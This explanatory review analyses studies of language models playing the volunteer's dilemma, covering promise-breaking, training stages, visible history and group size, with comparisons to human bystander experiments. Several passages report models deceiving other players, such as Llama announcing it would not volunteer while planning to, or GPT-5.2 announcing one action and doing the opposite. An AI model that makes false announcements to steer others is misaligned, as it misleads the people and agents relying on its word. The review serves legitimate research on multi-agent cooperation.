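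The models had not made these announcements themselves, and some hardly seem to have treated them as promises. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes this experiment, reports that when GPT-5 mini broke an announcement, its stated reasons ignored the announcement altogether 83% of the time, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B. These figures cover all six games in the study.

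The label "win-win" also assumes that everyone else does as announced. If all five players offer to volunteer and then make the individually profitable choice to back out, nobody volunteers and the round fails. Something very similar happened in the first round of the repeated game, when 98 of the 100 Llama players and 60 of the 100 Claude players offered to volunteer, but no player of either model did.

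The overall break rates in the two studies are close. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 60% of its announcements in the single-round game, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke 62% in the repeated one. The two Llama models broke 60% and 66% respectively, while GPT-5 broke 40% and GPT-5.2 broke 29%. The similarity is weak evidence of stable behaviour, because the models are different versions and the single-round study weights every situation equally, even those that would rarely come up in play.

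### Which way the breaks went

*When Agents Lie* does not report how often players offered to volunteer and then didn't, or how often they refused and then did, but the volunteering rates limit the possible split. Claude players broke 62% of their announcements and volunteered in only 26% of decisions. Even if they had first refused every time they volunteered, at least 57% of their broken announcements must have been offers to volunteer.

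After the first round, Llama's players mostly broke their promises in the opposite direction, by volunteering after saying they would not. They volunteered so often that these cases must make up at least two thirds of their broken promises. Much of this was planned. In at least 29% of all its decisions, Llama privately planned to volunteer, announced that it wouldn't, and then volunteered. A player might make this kind of false refusal, described above, in the hope that somebody else will volunteer. Llama behaved similarly in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally, by announcing that it would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one.

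Llama's false refusals made the announcements useless for choosing a volunteer, although they did not leave the group without one. This helps explain why a typical round had four volunteers when only one was needed.

The players' low ratings of one another reflected their unreliable announcements. Llama players rated one another about 1.7 out of 5 on average, as did Claude players, while GPT-5.2 players gave 2.2. Volunteering is the safe response when nobody trusts the others' offers, which fits Llama's high volunteering rate. Claude players trusted one another just as little, yet nobody volunteered in more than a quarter of their rounds.

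### Does GPT-5.2 learn to free-ride?

GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and 38% in the sixth, and the rate stayed above 30% until the end. No other combination of model and game in the study showed a similar rise. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 learns to exploit the game, free-riding more as other players show they are willing to volunteer.

If so, its players should have volunteered less as the game went on. The table tests this with volunteering and failure counts worked out from the average payoff in each round. (The counts reproduce all ten averages and come within about 0.01 of the published spread.)

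| Round | Announcements broken | Players who volunteered | Groups that failed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22% | 3 |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 6 |
| 3 | 26% | 24% | 2 |
| 4 | 33% | 20% | 5 |
| 5 | 36% | 24% | 6 |
| 6 | 38% | 18% | 6 |
| 7 | 33% | 21% | 5 |
| 8 | 31% | 18% | 5 |
| 9 | 33% | 17% | 5 |
| 10 | 33% | 13% | 8 |

Volunteering fell only from an average of 22% in the first five rounds to 17% in the last five. Between rounds 1 and 6, the rate of broken promises rose by 28 percentage points, while volunteering fell by 4. GPT-5.2 players already declined to volunteer 78% of the time in the first round, so their free-riding had little room to increase.

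The figures support part of the researchers' interpretation, since the share of players who broke an offer to volunteer at least doubled between rounds 1 and 6. In round 1, only 10% of players broke an announcement of any kind, so at most 10% can have broken an offer. In round 6, 38% broke an announcement. Only 18% volunteered, so at most 18% can have volunteered after refusing, and at least 20% must have broken an offer. Volunteering stayed almost level, so players must also have made more offers, volunteered more often after refusing, or both.

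Players did not benefit from dropping their offers to volunteer. The share who got the free-rider's dollar fell from 63% in round 1 to 52% in round 6, because more groups had no volunteer at all. If players had learned to exploit willing partners, that share should have risen. These groups averaged only about one volunteer per round, so there were few willing partners to exploit.

The private plans suggest another explanation. In nearly all the cases where GPT-5.2 broke a promise, its plan matched its announcement, and it changed its action only at the final stage. The researchers describe this as reactive rather than planned. Players who adjust to the announcements would behave this way, dropping out when others have offered to volunteer and stepping in when nobody has. But a player who makes an honest offer and then sees a chance to free-ride would produce the same pattern.

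### Groups that mix models

The study also grouped one player running one model with four running another, and had the lone player speak either first or last. This setup can test the idea of adjustment, which is that players break their announcements because of what they hear afterwards. If that is right, a player who speaks last should seldom break its announcement, because it learns nothing new between announcing and acting.

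The table gives each lone player's break rate and the difference between its average payoff and its partners'. Each row covers 200 decisions by the lone player in each position.

| Lone player | Four partners | Broken, speaking first | Broken, speaking last | Payoff difference, first | Payoff difference, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 54% | 43% | +$0.12 | −$0.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 33% | 52% | +$0.46 | +$0.55 |
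| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 49% | 21% | −$0.29 | −$0.48 |
| Claude | Llama | 86% | 81% | +$0.51 | +$0.54 |
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 36% | 56% | −$0.53 | −$0.60 |
| Llama | Claude | 34% | 52% | −$0.62 | −$0.49 |

Only the case of Claude playing among GPT-5.2 players fits the prediction well. When GPT-5.2 spoke last among Claude players, it still broke 43% of its announcements, and it had privately planned only 9% of those breaks. In about 39% of its decisions, it planned one action, announced the same action, and then did the opposite. It had heard everyone else before announcing, so new information cannot explain this. The model may have reached a different answer when prompted again, or it may have announced one thing to influence the others and changed course without having planned to.

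When a round fails, everyone loses the same amount, and when it succeeds, a volunteer gets $1 less than a free-rider. Each percentage point by which a player volunteers more often than its partners therefore lowers its average payoff by one cent relative to theirs. The lone Llama player that spoke first among Claude players earned $0.62 less per round than they did, so it volunteered 62 percentage points more often.

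The researchers describe the differences in this game as minimal and below 0.40, but nine of the twelve in the table are larger. The differences are small compared with those in the Diner's Dilemma, where the stakes are higher. In the volunteer's dilemma, the largest possible difference is $1, which would mean that one player always volunteered and the others never did.

Llama did more of the work in every pairing in the table, whichever model was in the majority. This could benefit its partners a great deal. Four Claude players averaged −$0.09 with a lone Llama player who spoke first, compared with −$1.39 in all-Claude groups. The Llama player averaged −$0.71, worse than its average of −$0.38 in all-Llama groups. The Claude players' average trust in it rose from 2.9 in the first five rounds to 4.2 in the last five, but the players still did not divide the work equally.

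The pattern is less clear in groups with two players of one model and three of another. Two Llama players earned about $0.50 more than their partners, whether those were GPT-5.2 or Claude. The rules don't explain why adding a second Llama player reverses the result, so the finding that Llama carries the burden of volunteering applies only to groups where one player is a different model from the rest.

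Speaking order made no consistent difference to who volunteered. If players had treated announcements as binding, the lone player should have volunteered more, relative to its partners, when it spoke last. It did so in three of the six pairings and volunteered relatively less in the other three.

The study attributes unequal payoffs to Llama treating announcements as commitments while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Its evidence is the compliance rate, or how often a player's action matches another player's announcement. In the volunteer's dilemma, when a lone Llama player spoke first among Claude players, its actions matched their announcements 81% of the time, while their actions matched its announcements 30% of the time.

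Matching is a sensible test in the Diner's Dilemma, where a player who hears "cheap" and orders the cheap dish is cooperating. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, a player who believes another player's offer to volunteer should hold back. A high compliance rate may only mean that Llama volunteered often while Claude offered often. To measure trust in this game, experimenters would need to record how many other players had offered before each decision and check whether a player volunteers less as that number rises.

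## How visible history and training change volunteering

Llama players volunteered far more often than GPT-5.2 players in the ten-round game with announcements, but the two models differ in size, data and training, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu and colleagues instead compared versions of the same model from different points in its training, and had each version play with a short and a long record of earlier rounds.

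### Three stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, teaches it the next-word prediction described earlier. The pretrained model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on demonstrations, or example requests paired with good responses. Finally, they either train it to favour whichever of two responses judges preferred or reward it for responses that score well.

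Liu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, taking one from each of three training stages in seven model families. The models are small, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In the last stage, four families trained directly on preferences and three used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards.

Three copies of one model played the volunteer's dilemma together for 200 rounds. The benefit was 2, 4 or 8 points, and the cost of volunteering was between 12.5% and 87.5% of the benefit. Each model played 60 games in which it could see the last 2 rounds and another 60 in which it could see the last 40. In the prompt, the chance of another round was 99% and the model's goal was to maximize its long-run payoff.

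### How often the models volunteered

The table gives average volunteering rates with 40 rounds visible, beside the rate in the mixed equilibrium of a single round.

| Cost ratio c/B | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After further optimization | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 80.6% | 51.9% | 46.0% | 65% |
| 0.375 | 76.6% | 49.3% | 42.6% | 39% |
| 0.625 | 75.1% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 21% |
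| 0.875 | 70.2% | 42.3% | 33.8% | 6% |

Volunteering fell at both steps, with about four fifths of the total drop occurring between pretraining and demonstrations. It also fell as the cost rose, but only by 10 to 12 percentage points, while the equilibrium rate fell by 58. The further-optimized models volunteered below the equilibrium rate when the cost was low and at over five times that rate when it was high. Their rate is close to the equilibrium at a cost ratio of 0.375 only because the two lines cross nearby, so the match is not evidence that the models were playing the equilibrium strategy.

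The averages don't show the large differences between model families. Each entry in the next table gives a model's volunteering rate at the lowest cost and then at the highest.

| Family | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After further optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 83% → 30% | 41% → 27% | 45% → 30% |
| SmolLM2 | 100% → 100% | 39% → 37% | 33% → 31% |
| DeepSeekMath | 97% → 96% | 46% → 36% | 17% → 12% |
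| InternLM2 | 36% → 36% | 45% → 39% | 54% → 45% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 98% → 82% | 87% → 64% | 72% → 43% |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 99% → 97% | 46% → 38% | 38% → 30% |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 51% → 50% | 60% → 56% | 64% → 46% |

Five of the seven pretrained models hardly responded to the cost. OLMo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade account for almost all of the average decline of 10 points among pretrained models. The order of the stages is reversed in InternLM2, where the pretrained model volunteers least, and partly reversed in Zephyr.

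The highest rates are probably not a sign of generosity. Pretrained SmolLM2 also took the cooperative action about 99% of the time or more in four other games, but it did the opposite in the Traveler's Dilemma. In that game, two players each claim an amount and both receive the lower claim. Whoever claimed less also gets a bonus, and whoever claimed more pays a penalty. The players earn most together by claiming high, but SmolLM2's average claim was only 4% of the way from the lowest allowed to the highest. The model may have favoured one answer label or position.

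After training on demonstrations, every model except SmolLM2 volunteered at least 4 points less at the highest cost than at the lowest. Part of the drop in volunteering may therefore have happened because models began to respond to the game, rather than because they became more selfish.

### A single decision and repeated play

Liu and colleagues also asked each model for a single decision, with no mention of past or future rounds. The further-optimized models volunteered about 3 points more often than the demonstration-trained ones in that test, but about 7 points less often in repeated play with 40 rounds visible. The gap between the two training stages therefore shifted by about 10 points, in the same direction in all seven model families.

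That consistency matters more than the two averages, because results varied widely between models. In repeated play, for example, further optimization lowered volunteering by 27 points in DeepSeekMath and raised it by 7 in InternLM2. A developer who tested only single decisions could easily misjudge how the last stage of training affects a group in repeated play.

The repeated prompt adds both a record of past rounds and a statement about future ones, so either could have caused the shift. The test with fixed past records, described earlier, helps separate the two. Telling models that the game would probably continue, rather than end, raised volunteering by 2.8 points at both stages, so the statement about the future is unlikely to explain why the gap between the stages changed. The record of actual play is the more likely cause.

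Models volunteered about 80% of the time in that test, averaged over the three stages, compared with 54% in repeated play. The prompts asked for an action without a rationale, and the researchers had invented the records, so either could explain the difference. In one of the seven invented patterns, odd- and even-numbered players swapped roles every round, which resembles turn-taking. The published averages combine this pattern with records in which everybody or nobody volunteered, so they don't show whether models would have continued the alternation.

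Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found a similar contrast when models predict human behaviour. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, they compared 120 pretrained models with their post-trained counterparts on more than 10,000 human decisions. The pretrained models predicted people's choices better in repeated games, by nearly ten to one. The post-trained models did better in one-shot games and in the first round of repeated games. The researchers argue that post-training pulls models toward textbook solutions and away from the reciprocity and retaliation that develop as people play. Predicting people's choices is a different task from playing, but in both cases the effect of post-training depends on whether there is a history to respond to.

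### Is less volunteering worse?

At the highest cost, the further-optimized models were close to the ideal rate of one volunteer in three, while the pretrained models volunteered twice as often as the group needed. Comparing their payoffs also requires knowing the share of rounds that failed.

Divided by the number of players, the earlier formula for the group's total becomes:

average payoff = B × provision rate − c × volunteering rate.

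Liu and colleagues do not report the provision rate or payoffs for this game. They calculate payoffs only for the public goods game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each act of cooperation adds a fixed amount to the group's total. In those games, models from both post-training stages earned less on average than the pretrained models, but that result does not apply to the volunteer's dilemma, where extra volunteers add nothing.

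The illustrative failure rates and payoffs below assume that all three players volunteer independently with the same fixed probability. At the highest cost, players who volunteer 33.8% of the time would fail in 29% of rounds and earn 0.41B each on average. Players who volunteer 70.2% of the time would fail in 3% of rounds but earn 0.36B, because several would often bear the cost when one volunteer is enough. At the lowest cost, players would earn more at the higher rate, with 0.89B at the pretrained rate of 80.6% and 0.79B at the further-optimized rate of 46.0%.

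The ranking reverses because the best probability of volunteering for independent players falls as the cost rises, from 80% at the lowest cost to 46% at the highest. The pretrained average happens to be almost ideal when the cost is low, while the rates after demonstrations and further optimization are closer to the best value when the cost is high.

Using average rates overstates how well the pretrained models do, because it treats families that volunteer 36% and 100% of the time as if they all volunteered about 70% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for each family and averages the payoffs, which are in units of B. Players who always volunteer earn the same as players at the mixed equilibrium, so the two share a column.

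| Cost ratio c/B | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After further optimization | Always volunteering, or mixed equilibrium | Perfect rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0.625 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 0.875 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

On this estimate, the pretrained models earn the most only at the lowest cost of volunteering, and even there they earn less than players who always volunteer. Demonstration-trained models earn the most at the other three costs, though their lead at 0.375 is negligible. Models from every training stage earn much less than players in a perfect rotation would, as any players who choose independently must.

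The assumption that the three copies choose independently could be badly wrong, because they all see the same record and may react to it in the same way. The small models in the Snowdrift game did this when they switched together. At the highest cost, a group with a volunteering rate of 33.8% could earn from 0.04B, if its members always made the same choice, to 0.70B, if almost every round had exactly one volunteer.

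Data on provision rates would settle which group of models earns more. At the highest cost, the further-optimized models earn more than the pretrained ones unless their provision rate is at least 32 percentage points lower. At the lowest cost, the pretrained models earn more once their provision rate is just over 4 points higher. These thresholds follow from the payoff formula and the published rates, so they hold whether or not the players choose independently.

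### The effect of a longer record

Three players can keep a perfect rotation going if they see only the last two rounds. If Ben sees that Cara volunteered two rounds ago and Ann volunteered in the last round, he knows that it is his turn. Players do not need to see 40 rounds for this, but a longer record could help them even out past differences, for example by letting whoever has volunteered least go next.

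Liu and colleagues compared volunteering when models could see 2 past rounds and when they could see 40. The change with the longer history was more negative in demonstration-trained models than in pretrained ones, and most negative in further-optimized ones. For the volunteer's dilemma, they report only the direction of the effect, not its size. Averaged over six games, including this one, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 point in pretrained models, 8 after demonstrations and 11 after further optimization. These averages should not be used as estimates for the volunteer's dilemma, because the other games reward cooperation differently.

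Later training can also partly undo the decline. Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron-Cascade family through four more stages and averaged its results over five games, including the volunteer's dilemma. With 40 rounds visible, cooperation fell from 46% in the pretrained model to 39% after training on human preferences, then rose to 53% after the next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its responses. Between those two stages, the drop in cooperation from showing a longer history also shrank from 20 points to 11, though it was still larger than the pretrained model's 8.

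In the volunteer's dilemma, such a decline can help the group. For example, if the cost of volunteering is high and a model volunteers 80% of the time when it sees two past rounds but 50% when it sees more, players who choose independently would be better off with the longer record. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same drop in cooperation would hurt the group.

### The memory curse

The idea that seeing more past rounds harms cooperation comes from *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by many of the same researchers. In it, copies of seven open-weight models played four games for up to 500 rounds, with 0 to 80 past rounds visible. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a two-player trust game, so the study did not test the volunteer's dilemma.

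Models usually cooperated more when they could see some past rounds than when they could see none. With no record, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 3% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions, and with one round visible it always cooperated. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, however, cooperation declined as the record grew beyond a few rounds, which the researchers call the memory curse. As the record grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% to 21%, while Mistral-7B's in the trust game fell only from 38% to 35%. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90% with two or more rounds visible.

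To find out which players were responsible, the researchers gave players in the same group different amounts of history. In the trust game, they paired a player that saw 2 rounds with a copy that saw 80. The player that saw more history cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 points. That player also took the second seat, which has different payoffs from the first, so the seat may account for some of the gap.

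The public goods game avoids that problem because all its players have the same payoffs. In groups of one short-memory and two long-memory players, GPT-OSS-20B's short-memory player cooperated 38% of the time and its long-memory players 5%. For Llama-4-Scout the figures were 91% and 90%, and its mixed groups cooperated more than groups in which everyone had a short record, so long-memory players did not always reduce their partners' cooperation.

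Another experiment tested whether the length of the record or its content reduced cooperation. The researchers kept 80 rounds of the trust game visible but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Model | Cooperation with the real record | With 78 of 80 rounds replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 84% |
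| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 45% |

The benefit mostly disappeared once half of the visible rounds were real. Llama-4-Scout, for example, fell back to 12%. The prompt contained as many rounds as before, so length alone cannot explain the drop.

### Why might a long record do harm?

The researchers propose that a long record shifts a model's attention from possible future gains to other players' past actions. They counted words in the models' rationales and found that language about cooperation became rarer as the record grew, while defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. Models that kept cooperating also used a larger share of forward-looking words. This association does not establish a cause, since a model that has stopped cooperating has less reason to write about future cooperation.

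They therefore trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 rationales from the public goods game, which they selected for forward-looking reasoning. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rose to between 96% and 100% in all four games, including the three it was not trained on. However, 98% of the forward-looking rationales ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught Mistral to cooperate whatever the situation. In the volunteer's dilemma, three copies of a model that always cooperates would all volunteer in every round, and at the highest cost each would earn 0.125B.

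Removing the written reasoning often weakened the curse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7% of trust-game decisions when it had to reason first and in all of them when it only had to answer. However, the researchers highlighted the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most for each model. In the public goods game, reasoning instead raised Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate from zero to 53%.

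*COOPSHIFT* adds a test in which models made the same public goods decision with past records either shown or hidden. When the game was likely to continue, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points in demonstration-trained models and 22 in further-optimized ones. When the prompt announced that the round was the last, the drops were 16 and 12 points. Contributing in the last round lowers a player's score whatever the others have done before, so the records should make no difference to a player who only wants a high score.

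### When the record shows whose turn it is

If the record of earlier rounds suggests that nobody else will volunteer, a selfish player in the volunteer's dilemma should volunteer, even in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a record of refusals to cooperate is a reason to refuse. The memory curse therefore might not carry over to the volunteer's dilemma.

Visible history could also have a worse effect here than in the prisoner's dilemma. In a perfect three-player rotation, two players hold back in every round, so a 40-round record contains 80 decisions not to volunteer and only 40 to volunteer. A model that has learned to treat holding back as betrayal would treat all 80 as betrayals, even though the players cooperated perfectly. A record of perfect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma contains no refusals.

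A third possibility is that models tend to continue whatever pattern they see. This would fit the trust-game results, in which an invented history of cooperation led to more cooperation. This tendency could help with turn-taking if a rotation had already begun. Researchers could test this by replacing the visible history in a volunteer's dilemma with 40 rounds of perfect rotation and checking whether the player whose turn it is volunteers next.

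Studies of pure coordination, where players have no reason to exploit one another, suggest that the form of memory matters. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents invent a code, one sending signals and the other interpreting them. Agents that kept a private notebook across rounds coordinated most reliably. Agents that saw only a window of recent rounds did worse once the vocabulary became too large for the window to cover. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that the notebook meant agents didn't have to work out the code again every round.

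A note of the volunteering order could serve the same purpose in the volunteer's dilemma. The players in *When Agents Lie* also kept notes, but they were prompted to record how reliable the others were, not whose turn came next.

Raw records may also obscure an emerging convention. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) uses a naming game in which pairs of agents in a network gain points by choosing the same name and lose points otherwise. The study's design assumes that a longer memory steadies behaviour but also preserves outdated information. In a volunteer's dilemma, a 40-round record would still include the confused opening rounds long after a rotation had begun, which could make the rotation harder to recognize.

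Larger groups would give a clearer test of whether memory helps. Five players without an agreed order need to see four past rounds to know whose turn it is. If a model can follow a rotation, it should do better with four rounds visible than with two, and any drop in performance from four rounds to 40 would be due to the extra history.

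## Group size and the diffusion of responsibility

A larger group has more people who could volunteer, but each has more reason to leave the job to somebody else. In the mixed equilibrium, the second effect is stronger, so the probability that nobody volunteers rises with group size. The table applies the earlier formulas to groups of different sizes, with B = 4 and c = 1.5 (a cost ratio of 0.375).

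| Players | Each player volunteers | Failed rounds | Average payoff in equilibrium | Average payoff in a perfect rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 14% | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 39% | 23% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 22% | 29% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 2.5 | 3.85 |

As the group grows, each player volunteers less often and the group fails more often, even though it has more potential volunteers. At every group size, Ann leaves her choice to chance only if the probability that everyone else holds back equals the cost ratio, 37.5%. The round fails if Ann then holds back too, which she does 38% of the time in a pair and 90% of the time in a group of ten. The failure rate therefore rises towards 37.5% but never reaches it.

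If people volunteer slightly more often than the equilibrium rate, larger groups can fail less often than smaller ones, contrary to the prediction, even if each person volunteers less in a larger group. In equilibrium, each player in a group of ten volunteers 10% of the time. If each volunteered at least 14% of the time, the group would fail no more often than a group of three in equilibrium. If they volunteered as often as players in a group of three, fewer than 1% of their rounds would fail.

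### How people behave in larger groups

The bystander effect is the tendency to help less when others are present. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) summarizes Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, in which an assistant faked a seizure in groups of two, three or six, including the victim. Participants were less likely to report the emergency in larger groups. However, each group had only one real participant, so the experiment could not show whether a victim was more likely to get help from a small group or a large one.

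Kopányi-Peuker describes a volunteer's dilemma experiment by Goeree and colleagues (2017), in which groups of 2 to 12 people played 20 times. Individuals volunteered less as groups grew, as the equilibrium predicts, but larger groups were more likely to have a volunteer. In an earlier experiment, Franzen (1995) asked 203 people to choose whether to volunteer in groups with 1 to 100 other players. Volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew, and people volunteered more than the equilibrium predicts.

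Kopányi-Peuker ran a larger test with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, who each played a single round. Everyone in a group received €10 if anybody volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. The formula gives the equilibrium rates in the table.

| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Equilibrium at €5 | Volunteered at €8 | Equilibrium at €8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
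| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

The volunteering rate hardly changed between groups of 15 and groups of about 100, although the equilibrium rate fell by a factor of about seven. Among the groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost. All 16 larger groups had at least one volunteer. In equilibrium, nearly half of the groups of 15 would have had no volunteer at the lower cost, and 79% would have had none at the higher cost. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the evidence on very large groups is limited.

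This success involved redundant volunteering. In the group of 103 people with the lower cost, about 22 volunteered, so together they spent about €110 on a benefit that one person could have supplied for €5. The group still earned 90% of the highest possible total because everyone received the €10 benefit. Groups of three at the same cost earned only 61% of their highest possible total, mainly because a third of them had no volunteer.

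Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, found that volunteering did not decline with team size. They advertised an ordinary job on a German online labour market, paying €0.90 to rate 30 user comments for hate speech and other features. Workers then learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If anyone volunteered, everyone on the team would get a €0.90 bonus.

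More than 2,000 workers took part, in teams of 3, 30 or 300. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, with no significant difference between team sizes. In a team of 300, that means over 150 people volunteered for work that needed only one. About 93% of the workers could recall their team's size, so they had not overlooked it. They also responded to incentives. Workers on their own volunteered less when the extra work was unpaid, and more when their bonus depended only on what they did themselves.

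The best evidence that larger groups can help more comes from *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2021). In this laboratory experiment, a "victim" steadily lost money until a bystander paid a fixed cost to stop the losses. There were one, two or four bystanders, and they gained no money from helping, so their only incentive to help was concern for the victim.

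Most people who were alone with the victim helped immediately. With one other bystander present, most waited several seconds, and with three others they waited even longer. They were also less likely to help at all. But victims with more bystanders were more likely to get help and got it sooner.

### Why larger groups often succeed

Campos-Mercade attributes this result to a mix of altruistic and selfish people. About 30% of participants never helped. If bystanders are drawn at random from such a population, the chance that all are selfish is 30% with one bystander, 9% with two and under 1% with four. An altruist may wait for somebody else to act, but can still step in if nobody does.

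The explanation works less well in a game where everyone chooses at once, because altruists have no second chance to help. Suppose that 70% of bystanders are altruists, who value the victim's rescue enough to help if alone, that helping costs them 37.5% of that value, and that nobody knows which of the others are altruists. In the mixed equilibrium, the victim gets help 70% of the time with one bystander, 86% with two, 77% with three and 66% with ten. Adding a second bystander raises the chance of help because the first may be selfish, but with further additions, free-riding among altruists outweighs this gain.

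The share of altruists also matters. If it were 90% in this example, a lone bystander would be more reliable than a group of any size. In a companion paper, Campos-Mercade (2020) similarly concludes from a model, a laboratory experiment and data from field experiments that one person is more likely than a group to produce the moral outcome when most people are moral, and less likely when most are not.

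Mistakes can have a similar effect. Goeree and colleagues' results fit a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which players usually pick the better option but sometimes the worse one. If each player has a 5% chance of volunteering by mistake, a pair has about a 10% chance of getting a volunteer this way, while a group of 100 is almost certain to get one.

Neither explanation accounts for the steady volunteering among Hillenbrand and colleagues' workers. Those who thought a teammate would probably volunteer were more likely to volunteer, the opposite of free-riding. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that these workers did not want to seem selfish, to themselves or to the employer, if others were doing their part. If so, a larger team tempts some workers to hold back and encourages others to join in, because someone else is likely to volunteer. The evidence for this is only a correlation.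 Workers estimated their teammates' behavior after making their own decision, and those who had volunteered may have assumed that others were like them.

Team size did have a significant effect when Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that the extra ratings had no use beyond the bonus. When work is useful, people may simply decide whether they want to help, and consider the strategic situation only when money is all that is at stake. A prompt that describes the volunteer's dilemma only as a table of payoffs is closer to the second case.

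### Three reasons for doing nothing

In the earlier example of a power cut in a street, residents may have different reasons for not phoning the electricity company. One expects a neighbour to do it and would rather save herself the trouble, which is strategic free-riding. Another feels less responsible for calling because fifty households are affected. Psychologists usually reserve the term diffusion of responsibility for this weaker sense of duty, though some economists and sociologists also apply it to free-riding. A third sees that nobody else looks concerned and concludes that the company must already know. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which people take one another's inaction as evidence that there is no need to act.

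All three residents behave the same way, but each would need a different change to get them to phone. The free-rider would call if she learned that her neighbours were away. The second resident needs somebody to make the call his responsibility, and the third needs information about the fault.

The volunteer's dilemma rules out pluralistic ignorance because every player knows exactly what happens if nobody acts. Free-riding and a weaker sense of duty both reduce volunteering in larger groups, so a single simultaneous round cannot distinguish them. Campos-Mercade distinguished them by when people helped. A free-rider who is willing to help may wait to see if somebody else does it first. A person who feels too little responsibility to pay the cost at the start has even less reason to pay it later, when most of the victim's money is gone, so the delays in helping point to free-riding.

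Experimenters could also separate the two by telling a player that there is a 50% chance that somebody else will volunteer, and changing only the number of other players. With a cost ratio of 0.375, a player who wants the highest payoff should volunteer regardless of that number. A player whose sense of duty weakens in a crowd would volunteer less often as the number rose. The test would work for language models as well as people.

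### Group size in the volunteer's dilemma with language models

No study found by early December 2026 measures how often language models volunteer, or how often their groups fail, as the number of players in a volunteer's dilemma increases. Liu and colleagues always use three players, while Xie and colleagues and *When Agents Lie* always use five. Comparing results across these studies would not isolate the effect of group size, because their models, payoffs and prompts also differ.

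*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* varies the group size from 3 to 10 but measures broken announcements. Nine models broke an average of 35% of their announcements with three players, 41% with five and 37% with ten, with no steady trend.

A model that always made the most profitable choice would break half of its announcements at every group size, as it would with five players. GPT-5 mini did so throughout. GPT-5 broke exactly one announcement fewer than half at every size. Its rate rose from 33% with three players to 45% with ten only because one announcement is a smaller share of the 20 situations with ten players than of the 6 with three.

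These rates don't show whether models feel, or act as if they feel, less responsible in a crowd. The most informative case is when nobody else has offered to volunteer. A model that still volunteers when nine others have refused is not leaving the job to the crowd, but the published rates for larger groups combine this case with all the others.

Larger groups of models may not succeed as larger groups of people do, because human groups benefit from the differences between their members, and copies of one model may not differ much. If ten players each volunteer 30% of the time, 3% of rounds fail when they choose independently, but 70% fail when all ten always make the same choice as each other, the same as for one player alone. The Llama and Claude groups in *When Agents Lie* all failed in the first round, and a few extra copies would hardly have helped them.

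Such similarity can be strong in groups of models that debate questions. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the correlation between pairs of group members at 0.56 to 0.85 for language models, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in the human data. The Ringelmann effect is a classic finding that people produce less per person as their group grows. The researchers call the resemblance a structural analogy and do not claim that models loaf as people do. Debate may create some of the correlation, if the models adopt one another's answers.

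### Costly help that nobody else can give

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) varied group size in a different game, where helping means losing points. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only one other agent can find out which. That agent can give up 0.1 points to learn the answer and pass on a warning, but it then also misses an easy question worth 0.35 points. If every agent chooses correctly, each receives a 0.5-point team reward. The table shows how often agents chose to help.

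| Model | Groups of 2 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 15% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 48% | 18% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 37% | 44% |

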